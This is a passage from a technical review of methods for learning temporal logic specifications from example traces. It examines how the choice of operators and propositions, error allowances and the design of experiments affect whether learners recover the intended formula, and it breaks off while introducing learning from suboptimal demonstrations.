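Here p ∘ p matches two moments in a row at which p is true, and the star allows any number of repetitions. The arrow means that whenever the trace so far matches the pattern on the left, the formula on the right holds at the last moment of the match. Another p must therefore follow every even number of p's from the start, so p can first be false only after an odd number of p's.

This PSL formula has five distinct parts for every n. Roy and colleagues show that every LTL formula consistent with the n-th sample has size greater than 2n. Putting 2n copies of X in front of p gives a consistent formula of size 2n + 1, which is therefore the smallest size in LTL. For n = 1, this is X X p again, which is smaller than the PSL formula. From n = 3 onwards, the PSL formula is smaller than any consistent LTL formula.

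LTL can't express the rule about odd numbers. If a user has that rule in mind, an LTL learner will return longer formulas as the examples get longer and never recover the rule.

Past operators also shorten some formulas, although they add nothing to what LTL can express about a whole trace. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002), in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, prove that removing them can make a formula exponentially longer. Their result is also for infinite traces. Imagine a panel with n switches and a light. The rule is that whenever the switches are set as they were at the first moment, the light must also be as it was then. A formula that can refer back to the first moment expresses this with a length proportional to n. The proof that LTL needs far more goes as follows:

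1. Suppose an LTL formula φ expresses the rule without past operators.
2. G φ applies the rule from every moment onwards, treating that moment as the first. Any two moments with the same switch settings must therefore have the same light.
3. An automaton that checks this has to remember, for each of the 2ⁿ settings, whether the light was on. It needs on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states.
4. LTL formulas translate into automata with only an exponential increase in size, so G φ must itself have a size of at least the order of 2ⁿ.

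The second step fails for the formula with past operators, because it refers back to the real first moment even inside a G. Laroussinie and colleagues add that the gap remains if repeated subformulas count only once, so Neider and Gavran's measure wouldn't remove it.

Current learners couldn't reach the panel formula in either language except for very small n. Another example from Laroussinie and colleagues is closer to the sizes these learners handle. It requires that an alarm ring only if there has been a problem, at that moment or earlier. With the past operator F⁻¹ ("now or at some earlier moment"), this is G(alarm → F⁻¹ problem), which has five nodes. The usual eight operators can express it as F alarm → (¬alarm U problem), which has seven. Some learners can also include "weak until" (W), which works like U but doesn't require its right-hand side ever to become true. With W, the rule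 is ¬alarm W problem, which has four nodes. Even differences this small greatly change how many rival formulas a sample has to rule out.

### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity seems to show that the choice of language hardly matters. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, the theorem guarantees a constant c such that every object's shortest program in A is at most c bits longer than its shortest program in B.

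To prove this, one writes an interpreter for B in A and puts it in front of the B program. The constant c is roughly the length of the interpreter, so it doesn't depend on the object. For an object whose shortest program has millions of bits, c is negligible.

An interpreter can easily be longer than a nine-node temporal formula, which takes about 30 bits in the ten-symbol code used earlier. The theorem then allows two languages to rank all formulas with fewer than ten nodes in completely different orders. In the opening example, three extra nodes for G p were enough to put X X p ahead of it.

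The theorem also doesn't cover changes of temporal operators, because LTL is not a general-purpose programming language and no formula can act as an interpreter. Without G, a formula needs three extra nodes each time it would have used that operator, rather than a fixed number added once. Removing past operators makes some formulas exponentially larger, and the rule about odd numbers has no translation into LTL.

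If formulas could begin with definitions, such as "G x stands for ¬(true U ¬x)", changing the syntax would again add only a fixed amount to their size. Counting distinct subformulas doesn't have this effect, because it only avoids counting identical parts twice. Written out in full, G p and G q are ¬(true U ¬p) and ¬(true U ¬q), which share only the constant true.

The effect of the operator set fades if the user keeps labelling varied traces. By the argument about identification in the limit, a learner eventually recovers the target in any language that can express it, but a user with only three labelled traces can't rely on this.

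### Grue and the choice of atomic propositions

The choice of propositions matters as much as the choice of operators. The philosopher Nelson Goodman explained why in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a new word, "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. The two statements are also equally short, but they make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after t.

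The same thing can happen with traces. Suppose a lamp is always either green or blue. One engineer records the proposition green. Another records grue, which is true if the lamp is green at the first or second moment, or blue at any later one. The first engineer labels three traces:

- acceptable: {green}
- acceptable: {green}; {green}
- unacceptable: {green}; {}

The second engineer's traces are identical to the first's except that they contain grue instead of green. The smallest consistent formula is G green for the first engineer and G grue for the second. Each formula has two nodes. If the lamp is green for three moments, G green accepts the run and G grue rejects it.

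One might object that grue is the more complicated proposition because its definition mentions time. That is true only if green is the starting point. In the first engineer's language, the rule G grue becomes

green ∧ ¬X¬green ∧ ¬X X F green

which has 12 nodes. In the second engineer's language, G green becomes exactly the same formula with grue in place of green. Each engineer can say that the other's rule is six times as long, and counting nodes can't show which of them is right.

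Goodman answered that people should prefer words they have often used in past predictions. This is sensible advice for choosing propositions, but it relies on people's experience rather than formula length.

The propositions people choose in practice are less strange than grue but have similar effects. If the traces in the hazard example recorded clear, meaning that the robot is not in a hazard, the intended rule would be G clear, which has two nodes and ties with F goal. Camacho and McIlraith's learner could return a formula about available stacks only because the traces recorded how many stacks were available.

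A well-chosen proposition can also turn a rule about order into a condition on individual moments. In Zhang and colleagues' model of a voting machine, an election official must not enter the booth after the voter has entered the password. ATLAS found the four-node formula G(officialInBooth → enterPwd), which needs no operator for order because the traces already record whether the official is in the booth.

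### Restricting the language on purpose

A user can try to choose a language that suits the task. A common method is to supply a template, a formula with blanks. For example, a learner might fill the blanks in G(? → F ?) with propositions or whole formulas. Neider and Gavran note that their solver can handle templates by adding constraints on the nodes' labels and links. Kouteili and colleagues restrict their learner to GR(1), a form of specification used to build controllers.

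Zhang and colleagues show that a template can still leave the learner too much freedom. In their example, two processes share a resource, and an analyst wants the rule that they never use it at the same time. Given the template G ?, a learner may return G F a1_0, which means that process 0 keeps returning to its unrelated work. For the rule that a waiting process eventually gets its turn, a learner given the template G(? → F ?) may return G(a3_0 → F a1_0). This formula means that a waiting process eventually goes back to unrelated work, and it doesn't refer to the resource.

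With ATLAS, the analyst can be more specific and ask for a formula G φ in which φ has no temporal operators and uses cs_0 and cs_1, the propositions about the shared resource, as much as possible. ATLAS then finds the intended rule, G ¬(cs_0 ∧ cs_1). For the second rule, the analyst requires the proposition after F to come later in the program than the one before the arrow, and ATLAS returns G(a3_0 → F cs_0).

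With traces alone, recovering the first rule required an invented trace in which both processes use the resource at once. The constraint removes the need for that trace, but the analyst has to know that the rule holds at every moment and concerns those two propositions, which is already most of the rule. The traces still matter because, if they never show process 1 using the resource, the four-node formula G(cs_1 → cs_0) meets the same requirements and is smaller than the intended rule.

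ATLAS can also compare a formula with an earlier one. In one example, a robot arm has the specification F green ∧ G ¬red, which requires it to reach a green region and avoid a red one. The designer then wants it to visit a blue region too. ATLAS keeps as much of the old formula as possible before minimising size, and it learns F green ∧ G ¬red ∧ F blue. A search for the smallest formula would drop any old requirement that the new traces don't test.

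Zhang and colleagues compared ATLAS with two other tools, Flie and LTLSketcher, on problems whose expected formulas they had chosen in advance, with a limit of three minutes per problem. Neider and Gavran's tool Flie lists solutions without constraints until an expected one appears. They gave LTLSketcher, which accepts templates, one attempt with the closest template it could express.

| Task | ATLAS | Flie | LTLSketcher |
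|---|---|---|---|
| Two processes sharing a resource | 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Voting machine | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Extending an old specification | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Weakening a rule that is too strict | 53 of 78 | 30 of 78 | 11 of 78 |

The constraints clearly helped ATLAS reach the expected formulas in time. But the researchers built these problems from their own use cases and wrote the constraints knowing the answers. The experiment doesn't test whether someone still looking for the rule would choose equally good constraints.

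### What richer grammars do

Research on program synthesis gives more direct evidence that a larger language can mislead a learner. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) studies tools that search for an expression meeting a formal specification. The tool proposes an expression that fits the examples so far, and a verifier checks it against the specification. If the expression is wrong, the verifier returns a counterexample, which the tool adds to its examples before trying again.

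They ran five tools on 180 problems about program loops, using six grammars. The smallest grammar allowed only equalities between integers, and each larger one added operations such as comparison, addition or multiplication. Larger grammars let the tools solve some new problems, but every tool also began to fail on problems it had solved with a smaller grammar. For example, CVC4 failed on 21 such problems when the grammar added multiplication by a constant.

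A larger grammar slows synthesis partly because it takes longer to search. To separate this effect from overfitting, Padhi and colleagues counted the rounds that the tool LoopInvGen needed. Among the cases in which a richer grammar made it slower, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67% and rose in 27%. More rounds mean that the tool proposed more expressions that fitted the examples but were wrong. Overfitting therefore contributed to the slowdown, though the larger search space explains more of the cases.

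On one problem, the smallest grammar was too weak to express a solution, the next needed 19 rounds, and the largest needed 88. The largest grammar and one of the medium-sized ones led to the same final answer, but the largest took 31 more rounds. Along the way, it produced complicated expressions with products of several variables, which were unlikely to hold beyond the examples.

They also proved that for any learner and any number m, a sufficiently expressive grammar contains a problem that the learner can't solve with m examples, however well someone chooses them.

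In these experiments the verifier rejected every wrong expression, so overfitting only made the search take longer. A temporal-formula learner with a fixed sample has no verifier, so it would return the first formula that fits the sample, even if that formula is wrong.

Fewer operators are not always better. In the opening example, removing F and G raised the number of formulas no longer than the target from 10 to 814. An operator helps if it makes the target much shorter, and otherwise it mostly adds competing formulas. Users don't know the target in advance, so they can't be sure which operators will help. Padhi and colleagues run the same tool with several grammars in parallel, which significantly improved all five tools. A user of temporal logic could do the same with several operator sets, then label a trace on which the resulting formulas disagree, such as {p}; {p}; {p}; {} in the opening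 example.

### Targets outside the language

The main drawback of a restricted language is that a learner can't recover a target the language can't express, however many traces it sees and however it chooses among consistent formulas.

Sometimes the learner can detect the problem. Suppose a user wants the robot to reach the goal and avoid the hazard, but restricts the learner to formulas G φ in which φ has no temporal operators. On the original four traces, the learner returns G ¬hazard and drops the goal. The user then labels the idle run {}; {}; {} as unacceptable. An acceptable run also contains moments when nothing happens, so any G φ that accepts that run also accepts the idle run. No formula of the permitted form now fits the labels, and the user can infer that the restriction was wrong. For any such sample, the full logic contains a formula that fits it, so a learner using the full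 logic never gives this warning.

But the learner can detect a bad restriction only when no formula within it fits. In one setting of Roy and Huang's experiments, the learner first searches only the formulas that match a hint about the type of rule, and widens the search only if none of them fits. Without hints, the version that compares all rivals never failed. With incorrect hints, it identified the target in only 74 of 100 runs on unrestricted traces and 43 of 80 in simulated environments. With more specific incorrect hints, tested only on unrestricted traces, it succeeded in 58 of 100. At least one kind of failure was trivial, because the learner returned F G a instead of G F a, and these differ only on the empty trace.

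The learner again succeeded in all 180 runs when it used incorrect hints about the rule type only to decide which formulas to compare first. The target formula remained a candidate, and the learner kept requesting labels until no competing formula was left.

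## Experiments on synthetic traces with a known target

Roy and Huang could count how often wrong hints led to a wrong formula because their "user" was a program that already knew the target. Most experiments on learning temporal formulas follow the same design:

1. The researchers choose a target formula.
2. A program generates traces and labels each one by checking whether the target accepts it.
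3. The learner receives the labelled traces, but not the target, and returns a formula.
4. The researchers evaluate that formula.

The researchers know the target, so in the fourth step they can check whether the learned formula is equivalent to it, but many experiments skip this check and measure something else. The way the program generates traces in the second step determines which wrong formulas remain consistent with them.

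### Speed and size as measures of success

In 2018, Neider and Gavran tested their learner on 192 samples generated from nine target formulas that express common patterns, such as F p and G(p → G q). For each target, they generated random looping traces with ten recorded moments and sorted the traces by whether they satisfied the formula. They measured sample size by total trace length, which ranged from 50 to 5,000 moments, so the samples had 5 to 500 traces.

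Every trace also recorded one extra proposition that the target didn't mention, to imitate the irrelevant facts in a real log. A formula about this proposition can fit a small sample by luck. If the proposition is true at the first moment of half of all traces, its values there have a 1 in 32 chance of matching the labels of five traces. When they match, a one-node formula about the proposition fits the sample and is at least as short as any target. Other short formulas about it could also fit. With 50 traces, the chance of the same match is below one in a quadrillion.

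Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, say that the learner in this experiment inferred correct formulas despite the noise. Neider and Gavran reported running times, time-outs and formula sizes, but not how often the learned formula was correct. Their second, faster method learns short formulas from small parts of the sample and then combines them, and they noticed that one of the short formulas was often the target itself. This is encouraging, but they didn't count how often it happened, and the remark is about the short formulas rather than the formula the method returned.

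Experiments still usually measure speed and formula size. Bathie and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 15,595 tasks in ten families, including every public benchmark for finite traces they knew of. The traces have 16, 32 or 64 moments, and each task has 5, 20 or 100 traces with each label. The standard method for making a task turns a known formula into an automaton and samples traces that it accepts and rejects.

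With a limit of one minute per task, their tool Bolt found a formula consistent with the traces for 14,374 tasks, and Scarlet, an earlier tool by Raha and colleagues, did so for 11,468. On average, Bolt's formulas were 1.01 times as large as the shortest formula found for the same task in any of the researchers' runs, and Scarlet's were 1.15 times as large.

This ratio can penalise a tool for finding the target. Suppose the target has eleven nodes and some two-node formula also fits the traces. A tool that returns the two-node formula gets a perfect ratio of 1, and a tool that returns the target gets 5.5.

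Some tasks of this kind can't test recovery. As shown earlier, a target made of several independent requirements needs a separate negative trace for each one. If a task has five negative traces and its target has six independent requirements, at least one requirement can be dropped and the formula will still fit the sample. Another family in the benchmark starts from a single positive trace and makes the negative traces by changing a few values, which leaves no broader rule for a learner to find.

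Bathie and colleagues needed a benchmark for speed, and none of this is a flaw in one. But they could report recovery for the tasks that allow it with little extra work. They already turn target formulas into automata, and comparing two automata shows whether their formulas are equivalent. Even comparing formula sizes would reveal some failures, because a returned formula shorter than every equivalent of the target must be wrong.

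### Asking for labels until no rival is left

Roy and Huang did check for equivalence. They used 20 targets over three propositions, ranging from F a, which has two nodes by their count, to formulas such as G((a ∧ b) → X c), which has seven. For these targets, the learner could ask about any trace. Another 16 targets belonged to four simulated environments: an office, a taxi and two layouts of a room with a locked door. For those, the learner could ask only about traces that the environment allows. They ran the learner five times on each target, for a total of 100 unrestricted runs and 80 runs in the environments.

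Each run starts with ten random traces, which a simulated user labels. The learner finds a smallest formula consistent with them and makes it the current formula. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a rival, meaning another formula consistent with all the labels so far.
2. Search for a trace on which the current formula and the rival disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent, and the learner discards the rival without asking anything.
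3. Otherwise, ask the user to label the trace. The label refutes one of the two formulas. If it refutes the current formula, the rival takes its place.
4. Discard every other formula that the new label contradicts.

The exhaustive version continues until it can't distinguish any remaining rival from the current formula. It recovered the target in all 100 unrestricted runs and succeeded in all 80 environment runs. Success in an environment means that the formula agrees with the target on every trace the environment can produce, so the two may still disagree on other traces.

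The unrestricted runs needed 16.2 labels on average and the environment runs 12.5, including the initial ones. Larger targets needed more:

| Size of target | Unrestricted: average labels (range) | Environments: average labels (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 (10–13) | 8.7 (5–11) |
| 3 | 11.4 (10–13) | 10.5 (7–13) |
| 5 | 15.7 (10–20) | 14.0 (9–21) |
| 6 | 18.6 (14–22) | 18.4 (17–19) |
| 7 | 20.9 (13–32) | no targets |

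Some environment runs needed fewer than ten labels, presumably because random runs in a small environment often repeat.

The number of labels needed grows much more slowly than the number of formulas. For targets of size 7, the learner generated 3.9 million formulas on average. If each label removed half of them, about 22 labels would leave one, and the actual average was 20.9. The same calculation gives 15.8 for size 5 and 19.0 for size 6, also close to the results. The match is partly luck, since many of the formulas are equivalent, but it shows how a user can rule out millions of formulas with about twenty answers.

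When the simulated user correctly named the type of rule and the learner searched that type first, the average number of labels fell slightly further, to 14.6 in unrestricted runs and 10.5 in environments.

Roy and Huang's theorem predicts the perfect success rate. The simulated user never made a mistake, and the learner searched all formulas up to one node larger than the target, within a limit on how deeply temporal operators could be nested. The target was therefore always among the candidates, and correct labels could never eliminate it. The learner also succeeded every time when it compared the current formula with the least similar rivals first, so its success doesn't depend on trying short rivals early. These results show that well-chosen labels are enough to find a target within a known size limit, but they aren't evidence that short formulas are usually right.

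A real user won't know the size limit in advance, and guessing too high can make the search use much more time and memory. For one target of size 7, raising the limit from eight nodes to nine increased the search to 31.4 million formulas, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. Roy and Huang leave tests with people and with mistaken labels to future work.

### What happens when the learner stops early

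The quicker version of the learner, which considers only three rivals at a time, stops if none of them leads to a question. Its success depended heavily on how it ranked the rivals:

| Rivals compared first | Unrestricted successes, of 100 | Environment successes, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 92 | 40 |
| Most similar in behaviour to the current formula | 64 | 40 |
| Least similar in behaviour | 100 | 41 |
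| Those whose question splits the candidates most evenly | 100 | 64 |

In every failed run, the learner stopped while distinguishable rival formulas remained further down the list. Ranking by similarity did worst in unrestricted runs because the most similar rivals are often the same formula written differently. If the top three are all rewritings, no query can distinguish them, so the learner stops.

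Environments have many more of these equivalent formulas. In the office, for example, any formula that requires the robot to start in a labelled cell is equivalent to "false", because the robot never starts in one. When the learner compared the smallest rivals first, it succeeded in only 5 of 35 office runs. The exhaustive version discarded about 300 equivalent rivals per environment run without asking the user about them. It needed only 1.8 to 3.8 more labels than the quick version in these runs, and at most 2.5 more in unrestricted runs.

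Testing each returned formula on new random traces worked well for catching failures when there was no environment. Of the 44 wrong formulas, 30 tests exposed 38, and 60 tests exposed all of them. In the environments, the first 60 tests exposed only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. Those 21 were all 15 of the failures in the locked-door rooms and 6 of the 105 in the office. The tests exposed none of the 15 taxi failures.

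The tests worked as designed. Passing 60 random tests gives 95% confidence that a formula's error rate is at most 5%, and the wrong formulas that passed had error rates far below that limit. Even a formula that is wrong on 0.2% of runs, the highest rate Roy and Huang estimated for these formulas, has a 55% chance of passing 300 tests. To find the runs where such a formula disagrees with the target, the learner has to search for them, as the exhaustive version does.

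### How often the first formula was wrong

Roy and Huang don't report how often the learner's first formula was already right, and readers can't work this out from the number of extra labels. That frequency would be the most useful result for judging whether a smallest consistent formula is the intended one.

The unrestricted runs needed an average of 6.2 labels beyond the initial ten, and each of those labels refuted either the current formula or a rival. A run can take six extra labels even when its first formula is equivalent to the target, because it may need all six to eliminate the rivals. It can also take six when the first formula is wrong but isn't refuted until the sixth label.

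A run that ended after exactly ten labels had no distinguishable rivals left, so its first formula must have been right. The ranges in the table show that this happened at least once for unrestricted targets of sizes 2, 3 and 5, but never for sizes 6 and 7, where ten random traces always left at least one rival. The first formula could still have been correct in those runs, because the remaining rival may have been one node larger than the target.

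For very simple targets, one can estimate the risk directly. Suppose the target is F a, and each of the ten traces is equally likely to have any length from one to six, with each proposition true half the time. F b is the same size as F a and disagrees with it on a trace when exactly one of a and b ever occurs. This happens on about 22% of traces, so F b agrees with F a on all ten about 9% of the time. F c, F ¬b and F ¬c each have the same chance of doing so. Ten random labeled traces therefore leave a tie fairly often, even for one of the easiest targets in the experiment.

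Roy and Huang already use a complete search to check the final formula against the target. Applying the same check to the first formula would give the missing number.

### Forty traces and a controller specification

Kouteili and colleagues give a better idea of what happens when a learner has only a fixed sample. They took 120 specifications for automatic controllers and generated 20 positive and 20 negative traces for each. All the traces are infinite and eventually repeat in a loop. Sixty of the specifications are the competition ones discussed earlier, and the other 60 have a form called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1".

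A GR(1) formula separates what the environment must do from what the system must do. The environment controls some of the propositions, such as whether a request arrives, and the system controls the others, such as whether it grants the request. The formula has the form

(I₁ ∧ G S₁ ∧ GF J₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘ) → (I₂ ∧ G S₂ ∧ GF K₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Kₖ)

where none of the lettered conditions contains F, G or U. The left side lists assumptions about the environment: how it starts (I₁), what is always true of it (S₁), and what it keeps doing again and again (the J conditions). The right side lists the system's guarantees in the same way. If the environment breaks an assumption, the system has no obligations and the whole formula is true.

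Kouteili and colleagues tested whether the learned formulas were realisable, meaning that some controller can make them true whatever the environment does.

They ran ATLAS, Zhang and colleagues' tool, on the traces with a three-minute limit and no constraints on the formula's shape. It returned 33 formulas for the GR(1) specifications, bringing the total to 51 with the 18 mentioned earlier, and timed out on the other 69 specifications. Of the 51 formulas, 12 were unrealisable. Kouteili and colleagues describe the other 39 as trivial separators, such as F followed by a single proposition, or simple disjunctions.

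One of the unrealisable formulas came from the specification of a buffer that passes data from several senders. ATLAS returned F x₁₆, where x₁₆ means that sender 16 makes a request. A controller can't force a sender to make a request, so it can't guarantee this formula. According to Kouteili and colleagues, every unrealisable formula failed because it required the system to bring about something only the environment controls.

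F x₁₆ is unlikely to have separated the traces by chance. If a formula is unrelated to the labels and the traces are independent, the chance that it accepts all 20 positive traces and rejects all 20 negative ones is at most one in a trillion. Even with a million such formulas, the chance that any of them fits is at most about one in a million. The requests of sender 16 must therefore have been linked to the labels, either through the specification or the method of generating traces.

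The way the traces were generated could easily create such links. A constraint solver produced half of the traces. Its positive traces satisfied all the assumptions and guarantees, and its negative traces satisfied the assumptions but broke a guarantee. The other half came from random sampling and often violated the assumptions. A trace that violates an assumption of a GR(1) formula is positive whatever the system does, so it provides no evidence about the guarantees. The random traces may also differ from the solver's traces in ways unrelated to the task, and more traces from the same generators could preserve those differences.

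Realisability is a different property from recovery. Suppose the environment controls request, the system controls grant, and the target is G(request → F grant). The table compares the target with two wrong formulas:

| Formula | Realisable | Equivalent to the target |
|---|---|---|
| G(request → F grant) | yes | yes |
| F request | no | no |
| F grant | yes | no |

If the target is realisable, an unrealisable formula can't be equivalent to it. But a realisable formula may also be wrong. For example, F grant allows the system to grant one request and ignore all the others.

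Kouteili and colleagues identify trivial formulas by checking for single-state controllers, but this doesn't measure recovery either. A controller that grants at every step has one state and satisfies all the realisable formulas in the table, including the target. Most of the real specifications are much more complicated than this target, so a formula such as F x₁₆ is surely a poor substitute for them. But the experiment doesn't measure how many of the 51 formulas were equivalent to their specifications.

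The researchers' own tool, GR1MINE, searches only for GR(1) formulas. It returned 98 formulas for the 120 specifications, all of them realisable. The restricted form makes realisability much easier to achieve. Guarantees of the type GF K can contain only propositions that the system controls, so the tool can't return a formula like F x₁₆. The simplest formulas it considers look like GF request → GF grant, which a controller can satisfy by always granting. The tool also tries formulas with fewer parts first, so it can drop a requirement that the traces don't test, just as an unrestricted learner can. The results show that a suitable form prevents one kind of useless answer, but Kouteili and colleagues didn't test whether the 98 formulas match the original specifications.

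### Corrupted traces

The experiments so far assume that every trace is an accurate record. Fahim and colleagues study what happens when a faulty sensor, for example, records some of the propositions incorrectly. Their main example is a heating and cooling system with the target

G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC)

The target rule is that whenever the room is hot and occupied (Occ), the air conditioning (AC) must be on at the next moment. Traces were generated from this target, and one proposition was altered within a short window of moments.

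They compared three learners. The first was the learner from Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, which tolerates some misclassified traces. The second was the same learner with the added requirement that the formula mention both AC and Occ. The third was their own, which allows for errors inside the traces. These are the formulas the learners returned:

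| Altered proposition and moments | Gaglione and colleagues' learner | Same learner, told to mention AC and Occ | Fahim and colleagues' learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC, 3 to 4 | ¬hot U X hot | G(AC → F Occ) | G(AC → Occ) |
| hot, 1 to 4 | F AC ∧ ¬AC | G(AC → Occ) | G(AC → Occ) |
| Occ, 2 to 3 | X hot | AC → G Occ | G(AC → Occ) |
| Occ, 3 to 4 | F AC ∧ ¬AC | (F AC) U Occ | ((F Occ U AC) → AC) → G AC |

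None of these formulas mentions all three propositions, so none is equivalent to the target. The most common one, G(AC → Occ), requires the room to be occupied whenever the air conditioning is on. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge that this reverses the direction of the rule, but they consider it closer to the intended behaviour than the other results. The formula would still be a bad instruction for a controller, because a system that never turned on the air conditioning would satisfy it, however hot the room became.

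Corruption is only one possible cause of these results. In this experiment, the learners could also misclassify up to 25% of the traces.

### What a 25% error allowance does

Gaglione and colleagues introduced the allowance because, when some labels are wrong, a formula that fits all of them may have to be long and complicated, with extra parts that describe only the errors. Their learner searches by size, as before, but stops at the first size at which some formula misclassifies no more than the allowed share of traces. It returns a formula of that size that misclassifies the fewest traces.

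Allowing misclassified traces makes recovery much harder. A learner that requires perfect consistency can reject a wrong formula because of a single trace. With 40 traces and an allowance of 25%, a formula may misclassify ten traces and is ruled out only if it misclassifies an eleventh. To recover the target, the sample must include at least eleven such traces for every wrong formula smaller than the target.

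Fahim and colleagues' second set of tests used six targets, five of which also appear in Neider and Gavran's list, with allowances between 14% and 25%. For the target F x₀, all three learners returned x₀. The formula x₀ depends only on the first moment of a trace, and the corruption affected only a later moment, so the corruption didn't change how x₀ classified any trace.

The allowance alone could explain this result. Suppose the sample consists of random five-moment traces, half of them positive. In a negative trace x₀ is never true, so the formula x₀ correctly rejects it. In the positive traces, x₀ has 31 possible patterns, and the formula wrongly rejects the 15 in which x₀ is false at first and becomes true later. Its expected error rate over the whole sample is therefore 24.2%, just inside an allowance of 25%. A learner with this allowance would often stop at x₀ even if every trace were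 accurate, although adding one node would give F x₀, which makes no errors.

The two-part code described earlier avoids this problem because, unlike a fixed allowance, it compares the length another node adds to the formula with the errors that node removes. With a 5% error rate for labels, correcting ten labels saves about 42 bits, while one more node adds only 3.3.

In another test the target was G ¬x₀ (x₀ is always false), but Gaglione and colleagues' learner returned G x₀ (x₀ is always true). This formula rejects every positive trace, even after one value in the trace has changed. Unless the published table contains a misprint, the learner can have accepted it only if positive traces made up no more than a quarter of the sample, so that a formula rejecting nearly every trace still kept its errors within the allowance.

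Fahim and colleagues don't state how many traces they used or how many were positive, and they report no results for the same allowance with accurate traces. Without this information, readers can't tell how much of the failure came from the corruption and how much from the allowance.

Their own learner handles corruption by listing, for each recorded trace, every version that differs from it in at most k values, any of which might be the real trace. For example, with k = 1 and the propositions a and b, the trace {a}; {b} has five versions, including the recorded one. A formula fits a positive trace if it accepts at least one version, and it fits a negative trace if it rejects at least one.

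Allowing for errors is reasonable when the records are unreliable, but it weakens the evidence from each trace. An accurate positive trace {p}; {p} would rule out the formula ¬p. If one value may be wrong, the real trace could have been {}; {p}, which ¬p accepts, so the learner cannot rule it out. The learner therefore needs more traces to eliminate short wrong formulas.

The comparison gives some support to Fahim and colleagues' claim that their formulas tend to be closer to the target. For the target G(x₁ → G x₀), their learner returned G(x₁ → x₀), and the second learner returned x₁ → G x₀. Of the 1,024 traces with five moments and two propositions, the first formula disagrees with the target on 131 and the second on 416. For F x₁ → (x₀ U x₁), both of these learners returned x₀ U x₁, which is wrong only on traces where x₁ never occurs.

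Some of the improvement comes from specifying which propositions matter. In the heating example, Gaglione and colleagues' learner returned F AC ∧ ¬AC when the values of hot were corrupted. Once it had to include AC and Occ, it returned G(AC → Occ), the same formula as the learner that allows for corruption. Fahim and colleagues judged how close the formulas were to the target by informally comparing their structure and meaning, and they plan to develop a formal measure of distance.

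## Evidence from human demonstrations and user judgements

In the experiments so far, researchers generated traces from a formula. A person who demonstrates a task starts instead with an intention, which they may never have put into words. They usually provide only a few traces, and *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) notes that these typically include only valid runs. Some people choose a run that makes the rule clear, while others do the job in whatever way is convenient, so their traces also reflect their habits.

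From positive traces alone, the smallest consistent formula accepts everything. Each method below therefore needs some other evidence, or an assumption about the person.

### Setting a table

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, recorded 71 demonstrations by six people setting a dinner table. There were eight pieces, and the food being served determined which of them belonged on the table. The researchers wrote the target themselves:

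- The person's wrists never come too close to a centrepiece.
- Every piece the meal calls for ends up in its place.
- The large plate goes down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl.

The learner considered only formulas that joined "always", "eventually" and "before" requirements with "and". Its prior favoured formulas with more requirements, because it included each possible "always" or "eventually" requirement with probability 0.8. The main likelihood function also favoured longer formulas, because each requirement that a demonstration satisfied doubled the formula's score for that demonstration.

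A smallest-formula learner restricted to such lists would return an empty list. Shah and colleagues didn't test such a learner on the table task. Their closest comparison was in a simulated navigation task, where they ran an earlier method that tries every formula of one length before moving to the next. With three clauses, it took 33 minutes and found none of the intended temporal rules. With five or ten clauses, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

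In the same simulation, they also tried a likelihood that gives all consistent formulas the same score. This put more probability on simple, uninformative formulas, and extra demonstrations didn't narrow the choice. The prior helps explain this. The task had nine possible "always" and "eventually" requirements, and the prior probability of including all nine is only 0.8⁹, or about 13%. If every demonstration satisfies all nine, this likelihood never raises that probability.

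On the table task, the result depended on the prior for ordering. With the prior that arranges the pieces into separate sequences, the target was always among the five most probable formulas. The other prior arranges them into branching trees, which favours longer sequences, and it added ordering rules that weren't in the target. With all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also required the fork to go down before the spoon, as people had done in all but four of them.

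Shah and colleagues say that extra ordering rules over-constrain the task but don't cause incorrect behaviour. That is true of a robot following the formula, which still sets the table properly. But using the formula to check other people's work would mean rejecting a correctly set table because someone placed the spoon first.

The paper scores each formula by dividing the number of requirements the formula shares with the target by the number that appear in either. The target has 12 requirements: one about the centrepiece, eight about placing pieces, and three about order, because "large plate before bowl" counts separately. Adding the fork rule gives a score of 12/13, or 92%. Dropping the centrepiece rule gives 11/12, also 92%. The paper summarises its results as a similarity above 90%, which could therefore mean either a harmless extra rule or the loss of the only safety rule.

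### An expert's verdicts

Shah and colleagues also learned formulas from an expert's judgements. They simulated 24 air-combat exercises, and the expert, acting as mission commander, decided whether each one had met three objectives. On exercises held out from training, the learned formulas had F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy for which 1 is perfect) between 0.67 and 0.88, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for neural networks.

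The third objective was to lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft. The traces already included a proposition that became false once losses reached 25%. With 18 friendly aircraft, losses can't be exactly 25%, so putting "always" in front of that proposition expresses the objective in two nodes. The learner found this requirement but added several others. For example, it required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and enemy losses to reach 75%. Shah and colleagues explain that these events often accompanied success.

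The longer formula scored 0.959 on its training data, so it misclassified at least one exercise. If the expert's verdicts followed the stated objective, the two-node formula would have classified every exercise correctly, and a search for the smallest formula would probably have found it. This is the best case here for preferring short formulas, although nobody ran that search.

### Assuming that the demonstrator is efficient

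Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, look for the shortest formula using only positive demonstrations. They point out that asking people to demonstrate failures can be unsafe if it means spilling a drink or hitting an obstacle. Instead, they assume that the person completes the task reasonably efficiently, for example by taking a short path.

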